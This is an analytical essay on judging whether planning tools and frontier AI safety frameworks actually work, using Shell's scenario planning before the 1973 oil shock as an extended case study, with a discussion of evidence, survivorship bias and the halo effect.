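# Unearned reputations of strategy tools, and how to check claims that AI safety frameworks work

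## What it means to say that a planning method or safety framework works

In scenario planning, an organisation writes several plausible accounts of the future and tests its plans against each of them, instead of relying on one forecast. The method owes much of its fame to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which adopted it in the early 1970s and, in the usual telling, was ready for the oil shock of 1973 when its rivals were not. Frontier AI safety frameworks are much newer. They are published policies in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Supporters credit these policies with making AI development safer. In both cases, the claim is that an organisation followed a procedure and things went better because of it.

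Shell made the first claim in its strongest form in *40 Years of Shell Scenarios*, an anniversary book written shortly before 2013. The book says the scenarios let the company respond faster than its competitors and brought gains "running into the billions of dollars", through refineries and installations that it sold or chose not to replace. The introductory note to Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), a *Harvard Business Review* article by the planner who had led Shell's scenario work, makes the milder claim that Shell's management was ready for an oil crisis, though not for its timing.

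When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it also reviewed the earlier versions. It wrote that the policy had pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, but that some other hopes had not come true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, is less favorable and describes the effectiveness of such frameworks as uncertain.

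### Strategy tools and safety frameworks

A strategy tool is a named, teachable procedure for planning or deciding in an organisation. Examples include PERT, a technique for scheduling large projects, and the Boston Consulting Group's matrix, which sorts a firm's products by market share and market growth. Wack gives a small example of scenario planning from Shell's French company around 1970. Planners there built four scenarios from two large unknowns: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up its oil market. Wack thought poorly of these scenarios because they spelled out obvious uncertainties and helped nobody decide anything. He thought a useful set separates what is bound to happen from what is still open, and changes managers' assumptions. This standard is demanding, and it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a firm practises the method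 or merely has a set of scenarios.

The core of a safety framework is a rule that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. This wording comes from Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) repeats it. To define X, a company starts with a plausible route to severe harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. From that route it derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Staff then run evaluations, which test how close a model is to the threshold. The results depend on how much effort staff put into drawing out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

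If the model reaches the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards. Some limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and others protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A company may also apply safeguards early, as several developers did in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would show their models had reached a threshold.

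In the remaining part, the company promises to withhold the model from release, or stop developing it, until the safeguards are ready. Not every framework includes this promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic's policy set both, but its 2026 rewrite moved away from hard commitments, as Karnofsky (2026) acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* the day the rewrite came out.

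Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require frameworks of this kind. But according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), outsiders often cannot compare or audit the frameworks' thresholds, so a company can justify its own pace of release while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors.

### Four claims inside "it works"

Someone who says that a practice of either kind works may mean any of four things.

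1. The adoption claim: the organisation has introduced the practice.
2. The adherence claim: the organisation does what the practice requires.
3. The decision claim: the practice changed a decision that would otherwise have gone differently.
4. The outcome claim: the changed decisions led to better results than would otherwise have occurred.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose a ferry company's manual requires the duty officer to check the forecast wave height before every sailing and to keep the ship in port if it exceeds three metres. The adoption claim is true because the rule is in the manual. But the officers skip the check on busy Fridays, so the adherence claim is false.

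Suppose the officers check every time and hold the ship whenever the rule requires it. If the captains never sailed in such seas anyway, the company follows its rule but no sailing has changed, so adherence is true and the decision claim is false. Or suppose the captains used to sail in four-metre waves and the rule now keeps them in port twenty times a year. If the ships handle four-metre waves without trouble, and the passengers drive round the bay on an icy road instead, the rule has changed twenty decisions without making anyone safer.

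The later claims depend on the earlier ones a little less strictly than the list suggests. An officer who skips half the checks may still stop a ship that would have sailed, so a lapse in adherence does not refute the decision claim. How much a lapse matters depends on where it falls. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's policy page, lists shortfalls that Anthropic found in October 2024, after a year under the first version. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly affects the later claims, but weak tests could, because safeguards are not triggered if nobody notices that a model has crossed a threshold.

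Claims about adoption and adherence concern things that happened, so a document or an audit can settle them. Claims about decisions and outcomes depend on what would have happened without the practice, which nobody can observe. Evaluators can only estimate it from an experiment, from similar organisations that did not use the practice, or from records written before anyone knew the outcome. A memo in which managers planned to build a refinery, followed by a scenario exercise and a cancelled order, is decent evidence for a decision claim. A director's memory of the same events twenty years later is much weaker evidence.

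Shell's book makes claims at several of these levels. It claims adoption when it says the company had scenarios in 1972, and outcomes when it says the company earned billions through them. Many of the claims between those two levels are hard to check. The book acknowledges that major decisions have many inputs and says that scenarios more often "implicitly informed the fundamental mindsets" behind them. This may well be right, but a decision influenced in that way would look the same in written records as one that scenarios didn't affect.

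Anthropic's list of successes also mixes levels. The claim that rivals published similar frameworks is about adoption, but it also implies that they would not have done so without Anthropic's, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs anyway. The claim that Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 is about adherence, and the claim that the policy spurred it to build better filters is about decisions. None of these claims is about whether the policy prevented harm. Outsiders depend on the company's own word for most of this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes that point even about the new reports meant to make Anthropic more transparent.

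### Why success stories mislead

A success story credits a good result to a particular practice, and people use it to recommend that practice. The story can be accurate in every detail and still be worthless as evidence that the practice works. Suppose 100 firms use a tool that has no effect, and ten of them prosper by luck. Journalists and consultants write about those ten and ignore the other ninety. Readers then see a success rate of ten out of ten, when the rate among all users is ten out of 100, the same as it would be among similar firms without the tool.

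Nor would the stories look different if the tool had some effect, good or bad:

| What the tool really does | Users who prosper, out of 100 | Non-users who prosper, out of 100 | Success rate in the published stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the chance of success | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Halves the chance of success | 5 | 10 | 100% |

Only the two middle columns, taken together, are evidence about the tool, and success stories provide neither column. Even those columns would mislead if users and non-users differed in other ways, for example because rich firms can afford planning departments.

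Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisations, explained to Krakovsky (2004) why this selection of winners occurs. Firms with failed strategies go bankrupt or change course, and the record of what they did is lost. His classroom example is that all successful executives brush their teeth, which doesn't show that brushing made them successful. The distortion is worst for risky practices, which tend to produce either very good or very bad results. When only the surviving firms are studied, these practices seem to lead to success.

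Writers also choose which feature of the winners to talk about. A firm has hundreds of practices, so a writer with a handful of successes can usually find one that they share. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a made-up population in which four of five showcased successes have some feature, but only six of all seventeen successes do, and the feature is more common among failures.

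They then tested whether such examples sway people who can tell that the examples are one-sided. They picked five start-ups worth over a billion dollars, each with one founder who had finished college and another who had dropped out. One group of participants saw the graduates and another saw the dropouts. Participants had to confirm that counterexamples existed, and then bet, for a one-dollar bonus, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout had founded another such company. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates. An executive choosing a planning method has more at stake and presumably thinks harder, but the experiment used only a table of names, without the storytelling that makes a business book persuasive.

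Even after firms have been selected for study, the halo effect can distort how people describe them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike identified this effect in 1920 as the habit of inferring specific qualities from a general impression. Rosenzweig (2007) applies it to business in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, arguing that good results make a firm's practices look good. In the late 1990s, observers praised the network-equipment maker Cisco for its strategy and its handling of acquisitions. After the technology bubble burst, they criticized it for the same things, although by Rosenzweig's account the company had hardly changed. Rosenzweig's best evidence is an experiment by Barry Staw, who told some groups that they had performed well on a task and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done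 well remembered more cohesion and better communication.

More data do not fix this problem, because a large sample tends to cancel out random errors but not errors that all lean the same way. Rosenzweig's example is *Built to Last*, the 1994 bestseller by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, which drew on more than 3,000 documents and paired each of its 18 admired firms with a comparison firm. Much of the material consisted of press coverage and recollections from people who already knew which firm had done better. In the five years after the study, profitability rose at five of the admired firms and fell at eleven. Rosenzweig grants that some decline is normal after an exceptional run, but a decline on this scale is what one would expect if the firms' earlier success owed much to luck and the book's "principles" were descriptions of winners.

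If a firm's results colour people's view of how well it plans, this halo effect will also colour their view of whether it followed a strategy tool. Observers will say that a prosperous firm fully adopted scenario planning and that a failing one used it only superficially, so no failure can count against the tool.

Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was and to remember their earlier views as closer to it than they were. Scenario planning is unusually prone to this, because a planner who writes six accounts of the future, as Shell's did in 1972, has a fair chance that one of them will resemble what happens, and people will remember that one. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) says that scenarios are not predictions, so nobody counts the other five as errors. Yet the magazine *strategy+business* credits the method with alerting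 Shell's directors in advance to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the oil-market collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. If people count a method's successes but not its failures, it will build up an impressive record whether or not it helps anyone make decisions.

It is harder to tell whether a safety framework works than whether a planning method does, because a safety framework succeeds when nothing happens. If 100 AI companies each followed a useless framework and one of them had a catastrophe in a given year, the other 99 would still end that year with a clean record. A year without a catastrophe is equally consistent with safeguards having stopped an attacker, no attacker having tried, or the models having been unable to help one.

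### Unearned and false reputations

A tool's reputation is false if the tool does not work, and unearned if the evidence people cite does not show that it works. A tool with an unearned reputation may still work. Armstrong (1996), in *Management Folklore and Management Science*, uses "folklore" to mean techniques that managers adopt without formal evaluation because others use them. Some folklore turns out to be sound. A tool can also look useless on thin evidence. In 1986, Greenley reviewed eight studies and concluded that formal strategic planning was not useful for manufacturing companies, which Armstrong says agreed with management folklore. Armstrong gathered 28 studies of formal planning, of which 20 found better performance with it, five found no difference and three found worse performance. This tally is rough evidence, since successful firms may simply plan more, but it favours planning,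 contrary to the folklore.

The Boston Consulting Group's matrix did worse in an experiment by Armstrong and Roderick Brodie, who asked people to choose between two investments, one that doubled its money over ten years and one that lost half. In the matrix's terms, the profitable project was a "dog", a product with a low share of a stagnant market, and the losing one was a "star". Of the participants who had received information about the matrix, 64 percent picked the losing project, as did 87 percent of those who used it as a decision aid. One reviewer called the task unfair to the matrix. The objection has some merit, because the experimenters built a case in which the matrix's advice was wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how often such cases occur in real markets. Still, the participants had the numbers to work out the returns, and most of them followed the label. That is evidence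 of harm, at least in this setting, which is a different kind of finding from showing that a famous anecdote does not hold up.

Such a discovery removes a reason to believe that a tool works, but it doesn't show that the tool fails. How much the lack of evidence should count against a tool depends on how hard researchers have looked for a benefit. If many good studies had looked and found none, "ineffective" would be a better word than "unproven". For now, "unproven" is accurate for AI safety frameworks, because the search has barely begun. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits exist.

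## Shell and the 1973 oil shock: what the planning documents show

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Less than two weeks later, Arab oil ministers meeting in Kuwait agreed to raise prices, cut production and stop supplying the countries they regarded as enemies. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

Shell's planners had been writing scenarios for more than two years by then. Wack, who led the work, wrote in 1985 that while preparing the 1973 scenarios his team could not tell when the oil supply would be disrupted or how far prices would rise, "but we knew it would happen". They told exploration and production managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refinery and tanker managers to expect slow growth from then on. By Wack's account, when the embargo began, managers across the world understood what was happening to their industry,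 and each national company could adapt without waiting for instructions from London.

Wack claimed that scenario planning led Shell to the right conclusion before the oil shock, and that its managers eventually acted on it. He did not claim that it predicted the date or the price. He wrote this twelve years later, when he was advising other companies on scenarios. His department's documents from the time are better evidence, and historians and a former colleague have quoted enough of them to check his memory.

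### What the planners wrote before the shock

The record starts in December 1967, when Shell's planners finished a survey of energy in the years 1985 to 2000. Fosbrook's doctoral dissertation, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), quotes the planners' warning of an "eventual downturn in the growth of the oil business", which they expected around the end of the century. Andersson's article *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), based on Shell planning papers now in Oxford, adds that the survey described two possible worlds. In one, trade and growth continued undisturbed. In the other, supply restrictions drove governments to intervene, and the big oil companies withered.

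Andersson also credits the 1967 exercise with the insight that "political decisions might control production levels". But she takes that wording from a Shell paper written in 1984, when the point was common knowledge in the oil business. Neither she nor Fosbrook quotes anything from the survey itself about a sudden rise in price.

In January 1971, Shell's planners gave low figures for future oil prices. They could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist three years later, quotes these figures in his memoir, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). However, the full title of the planners' paper, cited in *Oil scenarios for long-term business planning* (Jefferson and Voudouris, 2011), describes it as a forecast of "government take", the tax and royalty that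 a producing country collected on each barrel. Buyers paid more than that, because the price also covered the oil companies' costs and profits, so $2.75 may understate what the planners expected oil to cost.

Wack presented the first proper set of scenarios to Shell's executives in June 1971. He remembered four. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, Turnbull (2022) counts three, based on Wack's papers and British government archives. In one, the producing countries tripled their take in 1975, when they were due to renegotiate the Tehran agreement that fixed it. Others assumed slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Both Wack and Turnbull say the executives did nothing with the scenarios.

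Wack's team then studied how much oil each producing country had and how much money it could usefully spend. To meet the demand oil companies were forecasting, Saudi Arabia would have had to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. It would have earned far more than it could use, and inflation would have reduced the value of the money it saved, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, and from then on it would do better to sell less oil at a higher price. The planners found no country with both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the revenue. If they were right, no producing country had a motive to supply the growth that the whole industry was planning for.

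In September 1972 Wack took six new scenarios to the executives, in two families. In the A family, a gap in supply opened around 1975 and much higher prices followed. Its three scenarios differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners designed the B scenarios to be hard to believe, so an executive who wanted to keep ordering tankers could see what he was assuming. One of them, which they called "three miracles", required companies to find huge reserves in every oil province at once, producers to drain their fields for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident to interrupt supplies.

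The January 1973 scenario book put this analysis into the company's planning cycle. In a passage Jefferson quotes, the planners expected breaks in the price and availability of oil before 1980 in all three A scenarios. The highest price in the book was $6.15, in a scenario named "Energy Crisis".

In May 1973 the planners issued a 38-page report on oil and the world economy, known inside Shell as the Pink Book. It contained only one scenario, which the planners thought threatened the industrial world's well-being. They admitted that they had made "an extreme assumption", but they urged governments to attend to the threat. Of all the documents written before the shock, this report comes closest to a warning of what happened five months later.

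The table below compares Shell's figures with those of other forecasters. The mainstream forecasts come from the historian Nuno Luis Madureira, who collected them from the files of Western governments and state energy companies for a journal issue edited by Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*. The last row has two figures because the Gulf members of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, set both a government take of $7.00 and a matching "posted price", the official price for tax purposes, of $11.65 in December 1973.

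| Date | Forecaster | Figures, in dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Shell | At most 2.75 by 1975 and 3.50 by 1985, probably government take |
| June 1971 | Shell | Government take triples in 1975 in one scenario |
| 1971–72 | Western governments and state companies | 3.00 to 4.50 by 1985, in 1971 money |
| September 1972 | Shell | Supply gap around 1975; no price in the historians' accounts |
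| January 1973 | Shell | 6.15 in the highest scenario |
| May 1973 | Shell (Pink Book) | One crisis scenario; no price in the historians' accounts |
| May 1973 | British government think tank | 3.75, 6.00 and 9.00 in three scenarios |
| Before October 1973 | Shell and James Akins, as Madureira summarises them | About 5 by 1975, and 7 or 8 by 1985 |
| January 1974 | What happened | 7.00 government take, 11.65 posted price |

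In early 1971 Shell's planners were no more alarmed than anyone else. Even if their figure of $2.75 a barrel referred to government take, producing countries were collecting two and a half times as much by January 1974. By January 1973 the planners had changed their minds and could imagine prices well above the mainstream range, but their worst case was still only about half the posted price a year later.

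That comparison might be unfair to Shell. Jefferson calls the January 1971 figures "oil prices" although the paper's title suggests they are government take, and he may have mislabeled the $6.15 in the same way. If so, the "Energy Crisis" scenario came within a dollar of the real take in January 1974. But $6.15 was more likely a market price, since Madureira reports crude prices of about that size for Shell's forecasts. Someone with access to the scenario book could easily settle this.

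Jefferson himself claims to have done much better. He says that before he joined Shell, he gave its British chairman, Sir David Barran, a "best guess" of $10 to $12. He cites no document for this and published it about fifty years later, so it should be treated with the same caution as Wack's memories. Turnbull's article mildly supports the claim, reporting that the British government's three prices of May 1973 were similar to those Barran had warned of in October 1971. If that is right, Barran was quoting higher figures than his own planners had written down, and Jefferson could have been his source.

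Sources also disagree about when Shell's planners began using the "Rapids", the most famous image in their scenarios, in which the company is a canoe about to leave calm water. Wack places it in his 1973 scenarios. Andersson dates the start of the work to 1971. Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, thought up the term, and that the planners introduced it in the scenario book of October 1974. Turnbull illustrates the presentation of September 1972 with a drawing of a branching river, but the caption credits the October 1974 book. The date matters because an image introduced in October 1974, a year after the oil shock, would not show foresight. Perhaps Wack used the image in talks before anyone printed it. In any case, the book of January 1973 already argued that oil would become scarce, and that argument doesn't depend on the metaphor.

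### How good the foresight was, and who shared it

The planners correctly predicted that the era of cheap and plentiful oil was about to end, though they were off by about two years. Like everyone else whose forecasts Madureira examined, they failed to predict how much the price would rise. He adds that Shell's scenarios overlooked the recession and inflation that followed. Wack remembered this differently, writing that his team had simulated an oil shock at different points in the business cycle and so prepared Shell for a much deeper slump than it would otherwise have expected. Jefferson's account supports Madureira. When he arrived at Shell in January 1974, he found the current estimates of growth and inflation too optimistic. His new colleagues were worried that the oil exporters would be unable to put their money back into the world economy, which turned out not to be a major problem.

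Historians still disagree about what caused the shock, so it is unclear whether the planners were right for the right reasons. Madureira describes three explanations. The first is that the war aims of Egypt and Saudi Arabia were the main cause. The second is that demand had outrun supply for years while long-term agreements held the price down, so a jump was overdue and the war only determined when it happened. The third is that producing countries had begun to take control of their oil and therefore had a reason to save it. Wack's analysis fits the second and third explanations well. If the first is correct, the crisis Shell expected had a different cause from the one its planners identified.

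Wack's reasoning does seem to have been right on an important point. As the planners had worked out, several producers had no pressing need for extra income, so producers could afford to cut output. The cut of about five million barrels a day did the damage, while the embargo itself had little effect because oil companies rerouted tankers to get round it.

Other people reached similar conclusions without writing scenarios. James Akins, who ran the fuels and energy office at the US State Department, published an article subtitled "This Time the Wolf Is Here" in April 1973. He spoke Arabic and knew the governments of the region, and he reasoned from recent history and from what oil exporters stood to gain. According to Madureira, he and Shell's planners independently made almost the same price forecasts. In December 1971, officials at the French state planning commission wrote that a "major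 crisis" was probable between 1975 and 1990 and proposed raising France's reserve stocks from 35 days' supply to 60. Andersson mentions a 1967 study in which BP foresaw that OPEC would restrict supply, and Turnbull found that BP gave the British government much the same warning as Shell did.

So the scenario method was not necessary for seeing trouble ahead, though it may still have helped. Two of the three men Madureira credits with coming closest to guessing what would happen, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland, were scenario planners. But he picked them because they had turned out to be right. Wack and Newland had learned the method from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank whose scenario project also included many of the world's largest companies. A fairer test would be to count how many of those companies saw the oil shock coming.

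It is also unclear how much of Shell's foresight came from using scenarios. The planners had six scenarios in September 1972. During 1973, by Wack's account, they discarded the whole B family as implausible and treated the disruption as a fact, and the Pink Book described only one future. Their most impressive work came when they had more or less returned to forecasting, and the forecast was good because they had studied each producing country's motives. A defender of the method could reasonably answer that the planners learned by writing the B scenarios that there was no believable way to get enough oil. But an analyst could also ask what would have to be true for supply to keep up with demand without calling the result a scenario.

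### What Shell did with the warnings

The clearest testimony that Shell's planners changed its investments comes from Jimmy Davidson, who headed the planning department. He later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Jefferson, who reports this, traces the reasoning to the planning papers of 1971. The planners expected higher oil prices to make other fuels competitive, and in one of the 1971 scenarios coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy.

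In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, an American company with a design for a high-temperature, gas-cooled reactor. The purchase was expensive, and Shell eventually concluded that it could not build the reactor at a profit. Gulf bought Shell out in 1981. The planners had been right that oil would become much more expensive, but the investment based on that forecast was still a mistake, because nuclear plants took too long to build and cost too much. By June 1975 the planners were dismissing the world's alternative energy programmes as mostly "empty words and paper tigers".

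It is also uncertain whether the scenarios caused these investments. Turnbull dates the start of Shell's diversification to 1967, when Newland first warned of a crisis, and lists work on nuclear fuel, coal mines in South Africa and the purchase of the mining group Billiton. Fosbrook puts the company's entry into coal, metals and nuclear power in the mid-1960s, before the planners had written any scenarios. The survey of December 1967 also recommended that Shell move into neighbouring businesses, including chemicals. The 1971 scenarios may have pushed Shell further in a direction it had already chosen, but nobody has shown how much further.

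The executives' decision to warn governments is better documented, because the recipients kept files. On 5 October 1971, Barran told Edward Heath, the British prime minister, to expect a world energy crisis within ten to twenty-five years. Victor Rothschild, a former head of research at Shell who then ran the government's think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff, called Shell's analysis "dynamite". The Treasury and the trade department expected oil to get cheaper, and Heath shelved Rothschild's first paper on the subject to avoid confusing his ministers.

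Rothschild's staff tried again in May 1973 with a report built on three scenarios, EASY, SCARCE and CRISIS. They proposed that Britain stop closing coal mines, search harder for its own fuel, and make power stations able to burn either coal or oil. Heath took the report seriously enough to call a private meeting about it. Turnbull concludes that Shell's scenarios shaped the government's response to the crisis, and the report's use of scenarios is good evidence that Shell's work shaped how some officials thought.

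There is much less evidence that Britain was any better prepared. When the embargo came, officials in Whitehall were still arguing about whether saving energy was worthwhile. Ian Read, an official on loan from Shell, had drafted a study of the question and concluded that saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". Davidson presented Shell's ideas in Whitehall in December 1973, and he recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. Wack also wrote that his discussions with governments had convinced him they would react only after the event.

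Even the decision to issue the warnings may owe less to scenarios than it seems. Jefferson says that Barran discussed the early scenario work with Heath, but Turnbull traces the warning to an oil market forecast that Barran had requested in 1970, before the first scenarios existed. Turnbull also connects the executives' decision with a retreat in the French village of Lurs, where Wack and Newland wore down their audience over several days until they accepted the crisis scenario. Fosbrook dates a retreat at Lurs to May 1974, seven months after the embargo. There may have been two retreats, but the dates are too uncertain to strongly support the claim that scenarios led to the decision.

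There are also a few candidates from after the shock. Jefferson says that in 1975 Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because orders had picked up, and that he persuaded its planners, partly with the scenario team's work, that customers were only restocking. This is the right kind of evidence for a decision claim, with a named plan and a plausible account of what would otherwise have happened. But it rests solely on Jefferson's recollection of his own success, and he doesn't record what became of the expansion. Andersson credits the Rapids work with turning Shell's attention to exploration outside the Middle East, especially in the Niger Delta. But Shell was already in Nigeria, and Newland had run its business there.

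### Why historians disagree about the scenarios' influence

Fosbrook, the most sceptical of the historians, calls a direct connection between the scenarios and better strategy or higher profits "questionable". In a generally admiring book about the scenarios, Angela Wilkinson, a former Shell planner, and Roland Kupers, a former Shell executive, also described the evidence for a direct link to strategy as "circumstantial, at best". They reported that others in the company thought the scenarios had led Shell to waste large sums on efforts that went nowhere. Fosbrook argues that business journalists and consultants did much to create the scenarios' reputation later.

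Turnbull welcomes this as a useful correction but thinks it goes too far, because Wack's papers contain signs of influence on the company. The two disagree less than they appear to. Turnbull's best evidence concerns the warnings to governments and the interest in saving energy, whereas Fosbrook's doubts are about strategy and profit. They conflict only over diversification, where the dates are too uncertain to show who is right. Fosbrook overreaches in writing that the 1973 scenarios played no specific role in anticipating the oil crisis. The January 1973 book and the Pink Book plainly anticipated one, whatever the managers who read them did next.

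Madureira is more generous to the planners. He thinks that Wack and Newland, like Akins, had "guessed what was coming ahead", and that Wack's work changed the outlook of Shell's management. His evidence for the first claim is good. His evidence for the second is weaker, because his account of the planners relies on articles that Wack and other Shell planners wrote from 1979 onwards, and so provides little independent evidence of what happened inside the company. He also says that people outside Shell ignored the warnings. Turnbull's archival work is more convincing on this point, since Heath and Rothschild clearly did not ignore them.

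Andersson asks instead what the scenarios were for. In the late 1960s oil companies feared that producing countries would seize their fields and that Western governments would regulate them more tightly. In her view, Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that the world still needed international oil companies. The scenarios contrasted a pleasant world run by markets with a grim one full of government intervention. If she is right, the warnings to Heath were lobbying as well as foresight, and a planner who wanted them to influence policy had a reason to make them alarming whether or not he fully believed them.

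Forecasts used for lobbying can still be accurate, but on her reading accuracy was only one of the things Shell wanted from its scenarios. Their success would then be measured by how lightly governments treated the company afterwards, which is even harder to trace to a planning department than profit is.

All of these historians rely on an incomplete and partly hand-picked record. Former members of Shell's scenario team donated the main collection in Oxford, and many of its papers have no author or date. Shell opens its internal archives mainly to insiders and to historians it commissions. Andersson criticises the official company history for helping to turn the scenarios into a brand. Outsiders have very little evidence of whether, for example, a refinery manager changed his plans in the spring of 1973.

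### Shell's rise among the oil companies

Admirers of scenario planning often support the claim about results with a ranking, which usually puts Shell among the weakest of the seven great oil companies in 1970 and in the top two by the end of the decade. Fosbrook's chapter on Shell and the articles by Turnbull and Andersson don't compare the companies' profits in a way that would confirm or refute this.

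Even if the ranking is accurate, Shell's fortunes in the 1970s had several other possible causes. Shell and Esso had discovered the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971, and a fourfold rise in the price of oil made such a field far more valuable. Turnbull partly credits the diversification programme with this discovery because it paid for new geophysical work. But companies were already exploring the North Sea by 1967 and didn't need scenarios to decide to do so.

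Shell's organisation may also help explain its rise. Its national companies could make their own decisions, which was probably an advantage when the shock hit each country differently. Wack believed that the scenarios led Shell to decentralise further, but he also wrote that it was already less centralised than its competitors. Shell could also have climbed the rankings without doing anything clever if producing countries had nationalised more of its rivals' oil than of its own. The price rise brought all the oil companies what Andersson calls "spectacular profits", so Shell's profits alone don't show whether its planning helped.

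Shell's anniversary book says the company gained billions on refineries and other installations. This is the most specific claim about money, and a researcher could check it with Shell's orders for refineries and tankers in 1972 and 1973, the plans that those orders replaced, and the same figures for Exxon and BP. If Shell cut back before October 1973 and its competitors didn't, the claim would look strong. If all of them cut back in 1974, the scenarios would have had little to do with the gain.

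Shell's files may contain something close to a written counterfactual. Wack describes two "phantom" scenarios from 1973 in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. The planners used them to work out how much Shell would regret preparing too soon, so they must have estimated what preparing would involve. Nobody outside the company seems to have published those calculations.

### The verdict on each of the four claims

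Shell did adopt scenario planning, as its surviving scenario books confirm. It tried scenarios in 1971 alongside its existing six-year planning system, extended them to its central offices and some large national companies in 1972, and recommended them to the whole group in 1973. Adoption across the company was very recent when the shock arrived, and refineries and tankers take years to build, so the scenarios had little time to change what Shell owned by then.

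The adherence claim is only partly true. After the presentations of 1972, Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with one from the B family as a check. Wack wrote that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios in the months that followed, but he didn't explain how he got this figure. An admission of failure from the head of the programme is usually believable, but Wack had some reason to make the earlier response look poor, because he was about to describe the improved scenarios of 1973. He says that the new scenarios won over more managers and that "the events of October" convinced the rest, though by then the news could have convinced them without the scenarios.

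The claim that scenarios changed Shell's decisions is plausible for coal and nuclear power, where Davidson and Jefferson both describe a link. It is also plausible for Shell's warnings to governments, although British files confirm only what Shell did, not why. The claim is unproven for refineries and tankers, the decisions that matter most to the celebrated story. No historian has yet documented an order that Shell planned before a scenario and cancelled after it.

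The claim that Shell came through the 1970s richer because of its scenarios is also unproven. It may well be true, and Shell's archives may hold records that could show it. Among the investments that people who worked at Shell attribute to the planners, Gulf General Atomic has the best-documented result, and Shell would have done better without it.

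## How the story of Shell's foresight was made and spread

The first two articles that Shell employees published about the company's scenarios did not mention Pierre Wack. Hans DuMoulin, who headed energy and oil economics at Shell and belonged to the scenario team, wrote one of them with John Eyre, an analyst, in 1979. According to Fosbrook, who has traced this publishing history in the most detail, the *Harvard Business Review* rejected it late in the editorial process, and it came out in *Energy Economics*, a journal about modelling energy systems. DuMoulin and Eyre called scenario planning a "methodology for coping with uncertainty". They described two scenarios from 1974, one with high economic growth and one with low, and asked whether the world faced a second oil crisis. Their answers ranged from "mirage" to an abrupt fall in supply.

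André Bénard, one of Shell's managing directors, wrote the other, "World Oil and Cold Reality", which the *Harvard Business Review* published in 1980. He argued that exporters might respond to higher prices by supplying less oil, so oil companies and importing countries needed to save energy and develop other fuels. Although he spoke for the oil industry, he had no planning method to sell, and he recommended scenarios because they made people think about the future more than forecasts did.

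Wack's absence from these articles is weak evidence about his importance, since companies rarely credit individual employees in print. But unless Fosbrook missed an earlier version, the story of a visionary planner who prepared Shell for the oil shock first reached the public more than a decade after the shock.

### How Wack became the hero

Wack told that story himself in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Napier Collyns, a colleague from the scenario team, arranged their publication. By then Wack had retired from Shell and lectured at Harvard Business School, and he was advising companies on scenarios, so he stood to gain if readers believed in the method.

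He added a theory of why it worked. He argued that managers act on a mental model of the world and will ignore even an excellent report that doesn't fit it, so the planner's real task is to change the model. He also told a story in which planners see the crisis coming, managers resist, and events prove the planners right.

The business journalist Art Kleiner gave the story its spiritual side in "Consequential Heresies" (1989). He presented Wack as a heretic inside a large corporation and traced his way of seeing to the mystics Wack had studied with, G. I. Gurdjieff in wartime Paris and later a guru in India. Wack liked to consult what he called "remarkable people", but he told Kleiner that he only meant acute observers and that there was nothing mystical about the phrase, even though Gurdjieff had written a book called *Meetings with Remarkable Men*.

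Kleiner needed the work because his career in journalism was in a slump. Harriet Rubin, an editor at the New York publisher Doubleday, had commissioned the article for the pilot issue of a magazine about unconventional business leaders. The magazine failed, but Currency, Rubin's new line of business books at Doubleday, did very well. In 1990 she used Wack's example in the *New York Times* to argue that the next business bestsellers would "preach awareness", as the books she was publishing did.

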